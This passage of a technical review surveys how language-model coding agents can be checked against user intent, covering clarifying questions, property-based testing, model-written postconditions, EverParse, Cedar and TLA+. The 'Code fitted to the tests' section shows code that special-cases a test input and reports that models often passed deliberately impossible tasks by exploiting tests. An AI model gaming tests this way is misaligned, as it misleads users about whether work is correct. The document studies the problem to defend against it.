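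Without such instructions, the agents almost never asked. Even when the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, Qwen 3 Coder asked none. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, distinguishing complete reports from incomplete ones 89% of the time. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, found the same weakness in newer agents, using tasks in which the gaps in information become apparent only as the work proceeds. It also found that training could improve an agent's judgement of when to ask.

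The most recent evidence is *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which built 100 tasks from real freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each. An agent received an incomplete request, could ask a simulated client any number of questions, and then had to build the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the projects without asking questions, 49% with questions and 75% when given the full requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71%. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the nine models, completed 67% with questions, but the study tested only Luna and Flash without them.

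These gains may overstate how much a real client's answers would help. The simulated client knew every requirement, and another model checked its replies. The acceptance tests ran the software through a fixed interface, and the agents were told to ask about it. Part of the gain therefore came from learning how to start the program or which file format to use, which no agent could have guessed. But both agents also improved at explaining what the client wanted, by 30 and 38 percentage points.

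So asking still helps with models from 2026, and it helps a lot when the request leaves out many details. It is less certain that TiCoder's own method would still help as much, since none of these experiments tested it. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, suggests comparing a few targeted questions with approval of every test, which would show how many interruptions are worthwhile.

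Tests avoid the ambiguity that answers in English can have. If an agent asks what should happen to a number that occurs twice and the user replies "remove it", the agent still doesn't know whether to remove the extra copy or both copies. In *SWE-Clar*, the agents misstated between 2.8% and 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. An agent could guard against this by turning each answer into a test and asking the user to confirm it. The test would also catch a later change that broke the requirement.

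### When no candidate follows the user's reading

The case for stopping at a few well-chosen tests assumes that candidate programs disagree wherever the model might misread the user, that the user answers correctly, and that a program that passes the approved tests also behaves as intended on other inputs.

The first premise fails if none of the candidates follows the user's reading. Suppose a shop has a list of customer numbers in order of purchase and wants each customer listed once, at the position of their latest purchase. The list [3,1,3,2] should then become [1,3,2]. TiCoder's first question is whether it should become [3,1,2], and the shop owner says no. The second is whether [1,2,3,2,4] should become [1,2,3,4]. The owner wants [1,3,2,4], so says no again. Only three of the ten candidates survive, the ones that delete every value that appears more than once. If TiCoder stops there,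 it recommends a program that drops the shop's returning customers, although the owner answered both questions correctly. If the owner had typed the expected result, [1,3,2], no candidate would have matched and the problem would have been obvious. This is a reason to have users type the result at least once, even though they make more mistakes that way.

If all the candidates share one misreading, TiCoder finds nothing to ask about. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, explain why agreement between programs is weak evidence that they are correct. Let E be the probability that a program gives the wrong result on a typical input, and let I be the probability that two programs for the same request give different results. When two programs differ, at least one of them is wrong, so I ≤ 2E. Disagreement therefore guarantees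 some error, but if every program follows the same misreading, I is 0 however large E is.

In a test of 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval, disagreement among ten programs revealed about two-thirds of the cases in which a model got a problem wrong. Writing 50 programs instead of ten raised the detection rate by only eight percentage points. The missed cases may not all be misreadings, since programs can also share an ordinary bug.

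Candidates may also differ only on inputs that none of the tests contains. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares its tool, Socrates, with earlier ones that ask about inputs from a fixed set. Even with perfect answers, the earlier tools chose a wrong program in about 15% to 25% of tasks, mostly because the remaining candidates behaved the same on every input in the set but differed on others.

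One reply is to draw the candidates from several models. This helps less than it might, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice law questions instead of programs, and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

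But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A vote discards a correct answer that only one candidate gives, whereas TiCoder could use it, because a single disagreement is enough to produce a question and the user decides which side is right. Varied models should therefore help TiCoder more than these voting results suggest, provided it doesn't run out of questions before it reaches one that separates a single candidate from the other 14, which scores only 1/14.

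Sampling ten versions of a photo organiser takes far more computing than sampling ten versions of a short function. Lahiri accepts that sampling has this limitation for large blocks of code and for tasks that span several functions. A team could still apply the method to the few functions where a misreading would do the most harm.

### When the user gives the wrong answer

One of the tasks in the TiCoder study was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with this answer approved it, but half of those who had to type the answer themselves typed 3, the first number skipped within the list. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved a test that wrongly gave 3 as the answer.

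After one such mistake, TiCoder discards every correct candidate and keeps the wrong test among the approved ones, where it will reject correct programs in future. The researchers therefore consider it essential that users can skip a question.

If TiCoder asks whether Ann should come before Bob in the shop's sorted orders, an owner who accepts either order may well truthfully answer yes. TiCoder then discards the correct programs that put Bob first and saves a test that is too strict. None of the possible answers (yes, no and undefined) means that either order is fine, so the owner should skip this question too.

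Barnaby and colleagues replace individual inputs with multiple-choice questions about behaviour. For "remove duplicates", their tool, Socrates, might ask what should happen to a repeated number, and offer to keep the first copy, keep the last copy or leave the number out. The options come from the candidate programs, so they would omit any reading that no candidate follows. In a study, 18 computer science students answered 88.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 64.1% of questions about particular inputs and outputs. The gap was widest for photographs, where the students had to pick out people and objects, and narrowest for tables, at 93.8% to 86.7%. For a function on short lists of integers, a question about a particular input may be just as easy to answer.

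### Code fitted to the tests

The last premise is that a program which passes the approved tests also does the right thing elsewhere. A model can pass a test by writing a special case for its input, as in this program for the user who wanted repeated values gone:

```
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    if numbers == [1,2,3,2,4]:
        return [1,3,4]
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

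The code passes the user's one test but keeps a copy of each repeated number on all other lists. To measure how readily models exploit tests, *ImpossibleBench* (2025) altered coding tasks so that no honest solution could pass. The leading models of the time often passed anyway, and the stronger ones generally did so more often. These results show that a passing test is weaker evidence when the model has seen the test, but they don't give a rate for ordinary work, because they are a year old and the tasks were deliberately impossible.

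Whether the model has been given a test depends on how the developer uses the test. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes tests that a model is given before it writes code, tests whose results guide a revision, tests that select among finished programs, and tests that only score the final result. TiCoder uses tests to select among finished programs. The model wrote those programs without access to the tests, so it could not have fitted the code to them. That risk arises later, when the approved tests are part of the project and an agent changes the function with instructions to keep them passing.

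Writing the tests before the code keeps them from just recording what the program does, and it also helps the model. Fakhoury and colleagues put the benchmark's own tests in GPT-4-32k's prompt, and its success rate on MBPP rose from 67% to 78% with one test and 81% with all of them. A single TiCoder question did as well as all the tests. Even with every test in the prompt, about one program in five still failed, so a developer has to run the tests as well as show them. However, the tests in the prompt are also the easiest ones for the model to fit its code to.

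Hidden tests avoid that problem. The user could show the agent that [1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,3,4] and hold back two more tests: [7,7,9] should give [9], and [5,5] should give an empty list. The program above fails both. *SWE-Clar* also keeps its acceptance tests private until the agent has submitted its software. Hidden tests protect less if the agent learns which ones it failed and tries again, because it can use the results to guide its revisions. The tests also have to come from the user's own answers. If another agent derives them from the words "remove duplicates", it may expect [7,9] and [5], and the faulty program would then pass.

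## General rules checked by running the program

A hidden test can expose a program fitted to the visible tests, but only on the one input the test contains. A rule such as "every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input" applies to every list. A computer can check the rule without anyone working out the right answer first, so a developer can try thousands of lists, although each run checks only one.

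### What each half of a rule rejects

Lahiri's postcondition for the user who wants every repeated value removed has two lines. One requires that the result contain nothing extra, and the other requires that nothing be missing. The table shows the results of checking six faulty programs against these lines on the input [1,2,3,2,4], for which the correct output is [1,3,4].

| What the program does | Result | Nothing extra | Nothing missing |
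|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps one copy of each number | [1,2,3,4] | fails | passes |
| Returns the list unchanged | [1,2,3,2,4] | fails | passes |
| Always returns an empty list | [] | passes | fails |
| Removes repeated values and the last number | [1,3] | passes | fails |
| Removes repeated values and reverses the rest | [4,3,1] | passes | passes |
| Removes repeated values but returns the first survivor twice | [1,1,3,4] | passes | passes |

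Neither line is much use alone. A program can satisfy "nothing extra" by returning nothing, and "nothing missing" by returning everything. The last two programs satisfy both, so a user who cares about order needs another condition:

```
positions = [numbers.index(x) for x in result]
assert all(a < b for a, b in zip(positions, positions[1:]))
```

This looks up the input position of each number in the result and requires the positions to rise at every step. The positions are 4, 2 and 0 for [4,3,1], and 0, 0, 2 and 4 for [1,1,3,4], so both results fail. Only [1,3,4] meets all three conditions.

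A developer could get the same effect by requiring the result to equal `[x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]`, but that repeats the program `keep_unique`. If the same person or model writes both, a mistake in one is likely to be in the other. Separate conditions are easier to get right because each describes something the user can recognise without thinking about how to compute it.

### Property-based testing

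In *property-based testing*, a developer states a rule and describes the permitted inputs, and a framework generates inputs in search of one that breaks the rule. Here is the "nothing extra" line as a test in Hypothesis, a framework for Python:

```
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_nothing_extra(numbers):
    result = remove_duplicates(numbers)
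    assert all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)
```

Suppose `remove_duplicates` is the program that has a special case for [1,2,3,2,4] and keeps one copy of each number in any other list. Hypothesis might generate [12,-7,0,12,305]. The result contains 12, which occurs twice in the input, so the test fails. Hypothesis then *shrinks* the input: it tries deleting elements and replacing numbers with simpler ones, and keeps a change if the test still fails. It might reach [12,12] and then [0,0]. The developer sees that [0,0] gives [0], which makes the misreading obvious.

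Whether testing finds a fault depends on which inputs the framework generates. If a fault shows up on a share q of the generated inputs, n independent inputs reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If each list has ten numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000,000, only about one list in 22,000 contains a repeat, so a hundred lists would reveal a fault triggered by repeats less than 0.5% of the time. If the numbers run from 1 to 10, 99.96% of lists contain a repeat, so the first list will almost certainly reveal the fault. Hypothesis favours small numbers, which helps, but a developer who knows that repeats matter should ask for a narrow range.

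Some useful rules relate two calls. Joining a list to itself makes every number occur at least twice, so `remove_duplicates(numbers + numbers)` should return an empty list if the user wants every copy of a repeated number removed. A program that keeps one copy of each number would break this rule on any list except an empty one. Other plausible rules don't separate the two readings. For example, running the function again on its own result should change nothing under either. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* that rules spanning several calls are awkward to write as a postcondition of any one function. A property-based test avoids this difficulty because it can make both calls.

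Generating more inputs doesn't make up for a weak rule. Weak rules, such as "the program no longer crashes", also let through bad repairs by AI agents. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports on a study of 112 real security bugs, in which researchers checked agents' repairs against the tests that each project's maintainers had written for the real fix. The newest of three generations of Claude models stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61%. The gap between these rates slightly overstates the agents' failures, because at least one correct repair failed when the agent's own test clashed with the maintainers' test file. One repair to PHP stopped the crash by raising an error whenever the inputs looked unusual, which also broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle.

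A rule written for testing can also be the starting point for a proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) includes work on turning tests into proofs.

### Leaving the rule in the program

A developer can also leave a postcondition in the finished program as a *runtime assertion*. It needs no generator, because customers supply the inputs, but it has drawbacks that a test on the developer's machine does not.

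Checking a rule can take far longer than the work being checked. On a list of 10,000 different numbers, the "nothing extra" line compares each number in the result with all 10,000 numbers in the input, for a total of 100 million comparisons. A program that uses a dictionary needs only a few tens of thousands of steps to produce the result. Counting all the values once and looking up the counts solves the problem here. When no faster check exists, a team can check the rule on a sample of calls. It can also switch the checks off in production, sometimes without realising it, because Python ignores every `assert` when started with the `-O` option.

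The checks also use extra memory. Suppose a faulty function empties the caller's list and returns an empty list. `numbers` and `result` are then both empty, so "nothing extra" and "nothing missing" are both true. To catch this fault, the program has to copy the input before doing anything else and compare the result with the copy.

A wrong rule also does more harm in production than in testing, where it wastes a few minutes of a developer's time. In a running shop, an assertion that Ann's order must come before Bob's could stop the checkout even though the owner doesn't mind which comes first. Teams can limit the damage by having the program record a failed check and carry on, but then the customer may receive a wrong answer. Which is worse depends on the program. A mailing-list tool can probably carry on, but a program about to pay the wrong person should stop.

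### Rules that language models write

Writing these rules takes effort, so researchers have asked models to do it. Endres and colleagues had GPT-4 write postconditions from the English descriptions of 164 short Python problems. When they asked for a rule that captured the whole function, 63% of the rules held on every test of the correct program, and those that held rejected 85% of a collection of faulty programs on average. When they asked for a rule about just one aspect of the function, 77% held, but these rejected only 52% of the faulty programs.

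The better-known result comes from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects and their fixes. The researchers had GPT-4 and StarChat, a smaller open model, write ten postconditions for each function that a fix had changed. The models worked from the comments in the source file and, in one version of the experiment, also from the faulty code. A bug counted as caught if a postcondition passed every test on the fixed version and failed at least one on the faulty version. GPT-4 caught 47 of 525 bugs (9%) with the faulty code in the prompt and 35 without it. The one-in-eight figure that Lahiri cites counts the 64 bugs caught across both models and both kinds of prompt.

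In one of these bugs, a function that wraps text to a given width sometimes produced lines that were too long. The comment above the function described the width as the number of characters per line, and GPT-4 turned this into a check that no line exceeds that width. Even a very weak rule can catch a bug. Another function returned a starting value for a statistical calculation that makes sense only for non-negative numbers, and GPT-4's rule was that the result must be at least zero.

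A developer who had only the faulty program would find these rules less useful than the count suggests. The researchers used the fixed version to tell good rules from bad ones. At best, 39% of GPT-4's postconditions compiled and held on the fixed code, so when a rule failed, a developer would often not know whether the program or the rule was wrong. The tests also included ones written to reproduce each bug, so the experiment shows that a model's rule can detect a bug when given an input that triggers it, but not that anyone would have found that input.

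Endres and colleagues also compared the models with Daikon, an older tool that runs a program many times and reports conditions that were true on every run. On 101 bugs, they found only three cases where a Daikon postcondition separated the faulty version from the fixed one. Two of those three postconditions were wrong because they only restated values from the tests. One required a result to be close to either 1 or 1.5, although the correct function can return many other numbers. Daikon does badly here because it derives its conditions from the faulty program and so tends to record the fault as normal behaviour, whereas a model can use a comment that describes what the program was meant to do.

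That explanation is convincing, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The 101 bugs were the ones that either the models' postconditions or another tool, TOGA, had already caught, so Daikon got no credit for any others it might have caught. TOGA predicts the expected outcomes of automatically generated tests, and only five bugs were caught by both it and the postconditions. Many of the bugs TOGA caught involved a missing or unwanted error, which the postconditions could not describe because they applied only when a function finished normally. TOGA could not catch 52 of the 64 bugs that the postconditions caught, because no generated test reached the faulty code. This is a reason to leave rules in the running program, where real inputs may reach that code.

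These results are out of date because both models are from 2023. GPT-4 may also have seen some of the fixes in its training data, since the projects are public.

*Class invariants* are rules about a data structure instead of a single function. In a doubly linked list, each item points to the next one and to the one before. The invariant is that going forward one item and then back returns you to where you started. Every function that inserts, deletes or moves an item must preserve the invariant, so checking it after each operation can catch faults in all of them. Lahiri suggests that a well-chosen class invariant can replace hundreds of rules about individual functions. He gives no count, but the reasoning is sound for a structure that many functions modify.

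*ClassInvGen* (2025) had GPT-4o write such invariants for C++ classes together with test inputs, so that a program could discard any invariants that failed when the tests ran. The method did better than Daikon and than just asking a model for invariants. The researchers also applied it to parts of Z3, a widely used SMT solver, whose developers confirmed most of the new invariants. Their confirmation is better evidence than a benchmark score, because they know what the code is for. However, a true invariant is not necessarily useful and may never expose a bug.

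### An agent that tests Python packages

More recent work has the model test its own rules and interpret the failures. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent built on Claude Code. The agent reads a module's code and documentation, proposes rules that should hold, writes them as Hypothesis tests and runs them. It then considers whether each failure comes from the program or the rule, and whether each passing test was checking anything. In one run, the agent noticed that it had wrapped a test in code that suppressed every error. When it removed that code, the test failed and exposed a bug.

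The researchers ran the agent on over 100 popular Python packages with Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, and it produced 984 bug reports. Of the 50 reports they chose to review by hand, 56% described real bugs, and 32% described real bugs that were also worth reporting to the package's maintainers. They then had the model score all the reports against a list of criteria. Among the top-scoring reports, 86% described real bugs, and 81% described real bugs that were also worth reporting.

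The 56% is a rough figure. The researchers don't describe the 50 reports as a random sample, and even if they were one, the range would be about 42% to 70%. The 86% applies only to the best-scoring reports, so a team that reads only those will see fewer false alarms but may miss real bugs in lower-scoring reports. For a newer comparison, Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside security firms confirmed 1,726 of 1,900 vulnerabilities (90.8%) that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Those 1,900 were probably not a random sample either, and they did not come from property-based tests.

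The researchers initially reported five of the bugs the agent found to maintainers, who accepted fixes for three. In the numerical library NumPy, a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers. Values from this distribution must be positive, and the agent wrote a test for that. Its proposed repair was wrong, and the researchers had to trace the cause to a loss of numerical precision. So a model can state a correct rule for a function that it can't correctly repair. In another package, a function that splits a dictionary into pieces returned the first piece repeatedly. Checking the rule that the pieces should combine into the original dictionary exposed the bug.

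The fifth report was a false alarm. The agent expected a function that calculates the date of Easter to return a Sunday, but for some years in the Julian calendar it didn't. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the calendar systems differ. The rule was reasonable, but the agent couldn't tell from the code what the maintainers had meant.

This problem is likely to be worse for newly generated code. An agent can infer rules from NumPy's years of documentation and the many programs that call its functions. But if an agent has just written `remove_duplicates` from a one-line request, the only documentation may be a comment that repeats the agent's misreading of the request.

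### Giving the model the rule

If inferring the right rule is the hard part, giving a model that rule should help it find bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested this on *logic bugs*, where software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. These bugs rarely cause a crash, so automatic tools tend to miss them.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes the benchmark, which contained 21 known bugs, most of them in the database SQLite and the image library image-png. The model received the source code from before each bug was fixed. In the blind trials, it had to work out which rules the code should obey, while in the informed trials the researchers gave it the rule, or invariant, that the bug violated. Each method had three runs per bug, and the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs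 per run. A bug counted as rediscovered if at least one input produced different results before and after the fix.

The researchers compared four methods using Claude Mythos 5. In code review, the model read and investigated the code as an agent. In an informal correctness proof, it argued that the code was correct, but no verifier checked the argument. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs. Symbolic execution replaces the inputs with symbols and uses a solver to find values that make the program follow a particular path.

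| Method | Bugs rediscovered from the code alone | Bugs rediscovered with the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 confirmed by the engine |

In the informed trial of symbolic execution, the model had found 13 bugs by reading the source code before it used the engine.

The results support stating a rule even when nobody plans to prove it. Given the rule, the model found nearly every bug by reading the code and reasoning about it, and the rule only had to be clear enough for the model to apply. The results are less encouraging for testing on generated inputs. Fuzzing, which is closely related to property-based testing, found only one of the 21 bugs even with the right rule. But these are mature projects whose remaining bugs probably depend on rare inputs, so a new function may be easier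 to test this way.

But the researchers knew which bug they were looking for. A project like SQLite has many invariants, and they gave the model the one that the code violated, which showed it where to look as well as what should be true. A developer specifying new software doesn't know which rule the program will break, and might write 50 rules that the program obeys and omit the one it doesn't. A fairer test would use a list of rules written by people who knew the software but not the bugs. The gain would probably be smaller than the jump from 11 to 20.

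The models may also have remembered some of the bugs. When the researchers asked about them without showing the code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed up to 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed after that. Nine of the 21 bugs were not recognised by any model. In the blind trials, Claude Mythos 5.2, the strongest model mentioned, rediscovered five of those nine and ten of the other 12 by code review. Memory may explain some of that difference, although the unrecognised bugs could also be harder to find. Supplying an invariant could help a model recall a bug as well as reason about it.

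Models can infer many rules without help. The benchmark runs turned up 316 other bugs in old versions of the same projects, according to a model that checked the findings, and 127 of them were neither fixed nor known to the maintainers. But the researchers call "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" a continuing challenge. If an agent wrote the code from an ambiguous request, the source code may not contain the rule the user had in mind.

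## Specifications in a language made for one domain

A domain-specific language has the domain's concepts built into its notation. Python, by contrast, has no built-in notion of a duplicate, so a developer has to build a rule about duplicates from loops and counts, and can get it wrong. Descriptions in a domain-specific language are short because nobody has to define its concepts again, and exact because each concept has one fixed meaning. The language's designers also leave out whatever the problem doesn't need, which makes some mistakes impossible to write.

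With some of these languages, a tool generates the program from the description or runs the description directly. With others, the developer models a design and a person or an agent writes the program separately, so the program may not follow the model.

### A message whose length must match its text

Suppose the tills in a shop send short notes to the office. Each note starts with one byte that gives the length of the text, and the text follows. The note "Hi!" is then 3, 72, 105, 33, where the last three numbers are the codes for H, i and the exclamation mark. A C programmer might copy the text like this:

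```
memcpy(text, packet + 1, packet[0]);
```

The line copies as many bytes as the first byte specifies. If the first byte is 200 and only three bytes follow, the program copies those three and then 197 more from whatever comes next in memory, which could include a password. *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) calls careless parsing of attacker-controlled input a leading source of security vulnerabilities. It cites the Linux kernel's TCP code, where developers in 2019 fixed an out-of-bounds access that had been there for nearly 20 years.

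In 3D, the language for message formats, the note looks like this:

```
typedef struct _NOTE {
    UINT8 Length;
    UINT8 Text[:byte-size Length];
} NOTE;
```

`UINT8` is a one-byte number, and `Text` must occupy exactly `Length` bytes. 3D has no instruction for copying memory, so nobody can make the C programmer's mistake in it. The table shows what the generated parser does with three inputs.

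| Bytes received | Result |
|---|---|
| 3, 72, 105, 33 | accepts "Hi!" |
| 200, 72, 105, 33 | rejects the note, because 200 bytes do not follow |
| 2, 72, 105, 33 | reads "Hi" and reports that it used three bytes |

In the last case one byte is left over. 3D covers only reading the message, so the program that called the parser has to determine whether that byte is an error. That program could also ignore a rejection and use the bytes anyway.

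### How EverParse produces the parser

EverParse is the tool that compiles 3D. Its developers wrote small parsers for single constructs, such as a byte or a pair of values, in F*, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They proved those parsers correct, and also proved that combining correct parsers gives a correct parser, so nobody needs to write a new proof for each format. Let `serialize` turn a value into bytes and `parse` turn bytes back into a value. The proof establishes two facts for all values v and byte sequences b:

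- parse(serialize(v)) = v
- if parse(b) = v, then serialize(v) = b

The first means that a note stays the same when one program writes it and another reads it. The second means that no two byte sequences stand for the same value v, since both would have to equal serialize(v). Without the second, an attacker might get a forbidden message past a filter by encoding it in an unusual way.

EverParse then translates the parser into C. As Fakhoury and colleagues describe it, the C code stays within its memory and accepts exactly the messages the description allows. It also never reads the same byte twice, which matters if an attacker can change the byte between reads. Lahiri mentions Rust as a second output language, although the 3DGen experiments produced only C. A reviewer has far less to read in 3D than in C. One description of UDP, a basic Internet protocol, took seven lines of 3D and became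 158 lines of C.

Users of the parser must still trust the F* verifier, the translator and the C compiler. A fault in any of these could affect every format, but one repair would also fix every format, which is not true of handwritten parsers.

Microsoft has used 3D for network protocols in its products, including the Windows 11 kernel. Its engineers wrote about 5,000 lines of 3D over 18 months, and reported that this took "careful specification engineering and discovery". The 18 months are elapsed time, not working hours, but even with a verified compiler, the engineers clearly still had to do the slow work of finding out what the formats were.

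### From protocol document to parser

The formats of Internet protocols are defined in RFCs, public documents that mix English with diagrams. 3DGen has agents, powered by GPT-4, translate an RFC into 3D:

1. One agent reads the RFC and explains the format. Another has the 3D manual and writes a description. A third runs the tools and passes on the results.
2. The 3D compiler reports errors of syntax and type, and the agents correct them.
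3. A test generator turns a description into logical conditions and asks Z3, the SMT solver, for byte sequences that the description accepts and others that it rejects.
4. An outside judge labels each sequence valid or invalid. The researchers used Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic.
5. If a description conflicts with a label, the agents receive the failing case and revise the description.

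The generator can also compare two descriptions. Suppose the shop's document explains that "the first byte gives the length of the message". The length might cover only the text, as above, or the whole message including the first byte. UDP's length field, for example, includes its header. Under the second reading, the two fields become:

```
UINT8 Length { Length >= 1 };
UINT8 Text[:byte-size (Length - 1)];
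```

EverParse would compile either version into a correct parser. Z3 could find a sequence that only the second version accepts, such as 4, 72, 105, 33. Someone who knows what the tills send can then say whether that sequence is a valid note, which settles which version is right.

This resembles TiCoder's method, but Z3 searches all possible byte sequences instead of only the tests that a model wrote. If Z3 proves that both descriptions accept exactly the same sequences, they are equivalent. No tool can always determine whether two Python programs are equivalent, but 3D is so restricted that Z3 rarely ran out of time. Like TiCoder, this method can't detect a misreading that every candidate shares.

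### What the agents got right

Fakhoury and colleagues tried 3DGen on 20 network formats, with five attempts at each. For nine formats, at least one description agreed with all of Wireshark's labels, though only 23 of the 100 attempts succeeded. For the other 11, the researchers concluded that the agents had followed the RFC and that Wireshark was wrong, mostly because it accepted packets it should have rejected. After two of the researchers corrected the labels by hand using the RFCs, every format had at least one description that passed.

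Lahiri reports the 20 formats without mentioning the hand correction, and his examples, DNS, TLS extensions and QUIC, are not among the 20. The corrected figure is weaker evidence than the first, because people changed the labels after seeing where the agents disagreed with them. Many of the corrections look right. For example, the RFC for GRE, a protocol for wrapping one packet inside another, requires a version number of zero, and Wireshark didn't enforce this. The researchers suspect this is because a variant of GRE uses version 1. A parser that follows the RFC exactly would reject the variant. That would be correct for some users but a fault for anyone whose network carries the variant.

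The tests also missed errors. Eight formats ended up with more than one passing description, and for seven of them Z3 found at least two that differed in meaning. One description of ARP, which matches network addresses to devices, wrongly allowed extra data at the end, and none of the tests included any. The researchers suggest that a user could always choose the stricter description. This would have worked for ARP, but a user who needs the GRE variant should choose the more permissive one.

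EverParse's developers had already written descriptions for seven formats by hand. The agents' descriptions were equivalent to these for two formats and lacked constraints for two others. For the remaining three, the developers' descriptions were wrong; the one for UDP lacked a constraint on the length field, and the other two each had a field of the wrong size. EverParse would have compiled all three into parsers that provably followed the incorrect descriptions. The developers accepted the corrections.

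The researchers did not measure how much work 3DGen saves. They themselves cut long RFCs down to the relevant pages, and they say that getting Wireshark to label the tests took non-trivial work. A current model would probably make fewer syntax errors than GPT-4, but the RFCs would be just as ambiguous.

### Access rules in Cedar

Amazon's Cedar is a language for rules about who may do what in an application. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) illustrates it with a to-do application called TinyTodo, in which interns may not create new lists. The rule looks roughly like this:

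```
forbid (
    principal in Team::"interns",
    action == Action::"CreateList",
    resource == Application::"TinyTodo"
);
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource is what they want to act on. A manager who can't program could probably confirm that this is the intended rule. The application sends each request to Cedar's evaluator, which applies the rules directly, without generating code from them, and returns a decision. Cedar keeps the rules in one place, whereas developers without such a language tend to scatter these checks through the program, and a reviewer has to find them all. A developer using Cedar can still forget to make the application call the evaluator.

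*Cedar* (2024) explains that the designers kept the language simple enough to translate into logic without losing or adding anything. After an agent reorganises a set of rules, a team can therefore use a solver to check whether any request would now get a different decision. The old rules serve as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one, but the check won't detect any mistakes the new rules inherit from them.

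An exact meaning can still surprise people. Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error when it is evaluated. Suppose a `forbid` rule blocks contractors whose contract has ended, but one contractor's record has no end date. The rule causes an error and has no effect, so another rule may let the contractor in. Cedar's validator can help catch such mistakes in advance only if the author knows to use it.

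Cedar's designers proved properties of the language using a model of it in Lean. Applications run a separate implementation in Rust, so the proofs are useful only to the extent that the Rust program behaves like the model. Every language for modelling a design has this problem.

### Modelling a design in TLA+

TLA+ is the usual language for modelling systems in which several things happen at once. A model has variables, a starting state and *actions*, which are the steps that can change the state. Suppose the shop has one copy of a book left, and two servers each handle a purchase by checking the stock and then selling the book:

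```
Check(s) == /\ step[s] = "start"
            /\ stock > 0
            /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![s] = "paying"]
            /\ stock' = stock

Sell(s) ==  /\ step[s] = "paying"
            /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![s] = "done"]
            /\ stock' = stock - 1

NeverNegative == stock >= 0
```

Here `==` introduces a definition, `/\` means "and", and a prime marks the value after the step. The last line is an invariant. Quint is a newer language based on the same logic, with syntax closer to ordinary programming languages. It groups the conditions of an action inside `all { ... }` instead of joining them with `/\`.

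A *model checker* explores the states that the actions can reach. If both servers begin at "start" with one book in stock, there are nine reachable states. In one of them the stock is -1, and TLC, the most widely used checker for TLA+, can print the steps that lead there, in which both servers check before either sells. An ordinary test would find this only if the two purchases happened to overlap. In TLA+, any action whose conditions hold may come next, so the possibility is hard to overlook.

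Real systems have far more states, so a model has to leave things out. The model of the shop omits the book's title and price because they don't affect whether the shop sells it twice. Deciding what matters takes skill. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that TLC still visited 393 million distinct states for one part of CometBFT, a system that keeps copies of data consistent across servers.

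The developer can fix the design by combining the check and the sale into one action. The invariant then holds in every reachable state of the model. But TLC examined only the model, so if an agent writes code that checks and sells in two steps, the shop can still sell the same book twice.

### Checking the code against the model

*Trace validation* tests whether code follows a model. A developer adds code that records each action and the resulting state while the program runs, and a tool checks whether the model allows that sequence. Suppose the shop's program logs only sales. The entry "server A sold, 0 left" fits both the original model and the repaired one. If the log also contains "server B sold, -1 left", the repaired model doesn't allow the sequence, and the developer learns that the code doesn't follow that model. A log recorded when the shop has few customers might not contain the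 second entry, so the test could miss the problem.

Model checking can show that every sequence of steps the model allows satisfies the invariant. This proves that the code satisfies the invariant only if the model allows every sequence the code can produce. Recorded traces are a small sample of those sequences, so they can disprove that condition but cannot prove it.

A model can also pass trace validation by allowing too much. A model that let any server do anything at any time would match every log but violate the invariant. Specula, a system in which coding agents write TLA+ models of existing programs, therefore repeats both trace validation and model checking after each repair. In one case, an agent changed a model of Kudu, a data store, to match a recorded trace. The new model passed trace validation, but model checking showed that it wrongly let a delayed message delete data the servers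 had already agreed on.

### Models that language models write

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models write TLA+ models of real code. It covers eleven systems, from a simple lock in an operating system to databases spread over several servers. It checks whether each TLA+ model has valid syntax, whether TLC can run it, how many of the code's recorded actions it reproduces (*conformance*), and how many expert-written invariants it satisfies.

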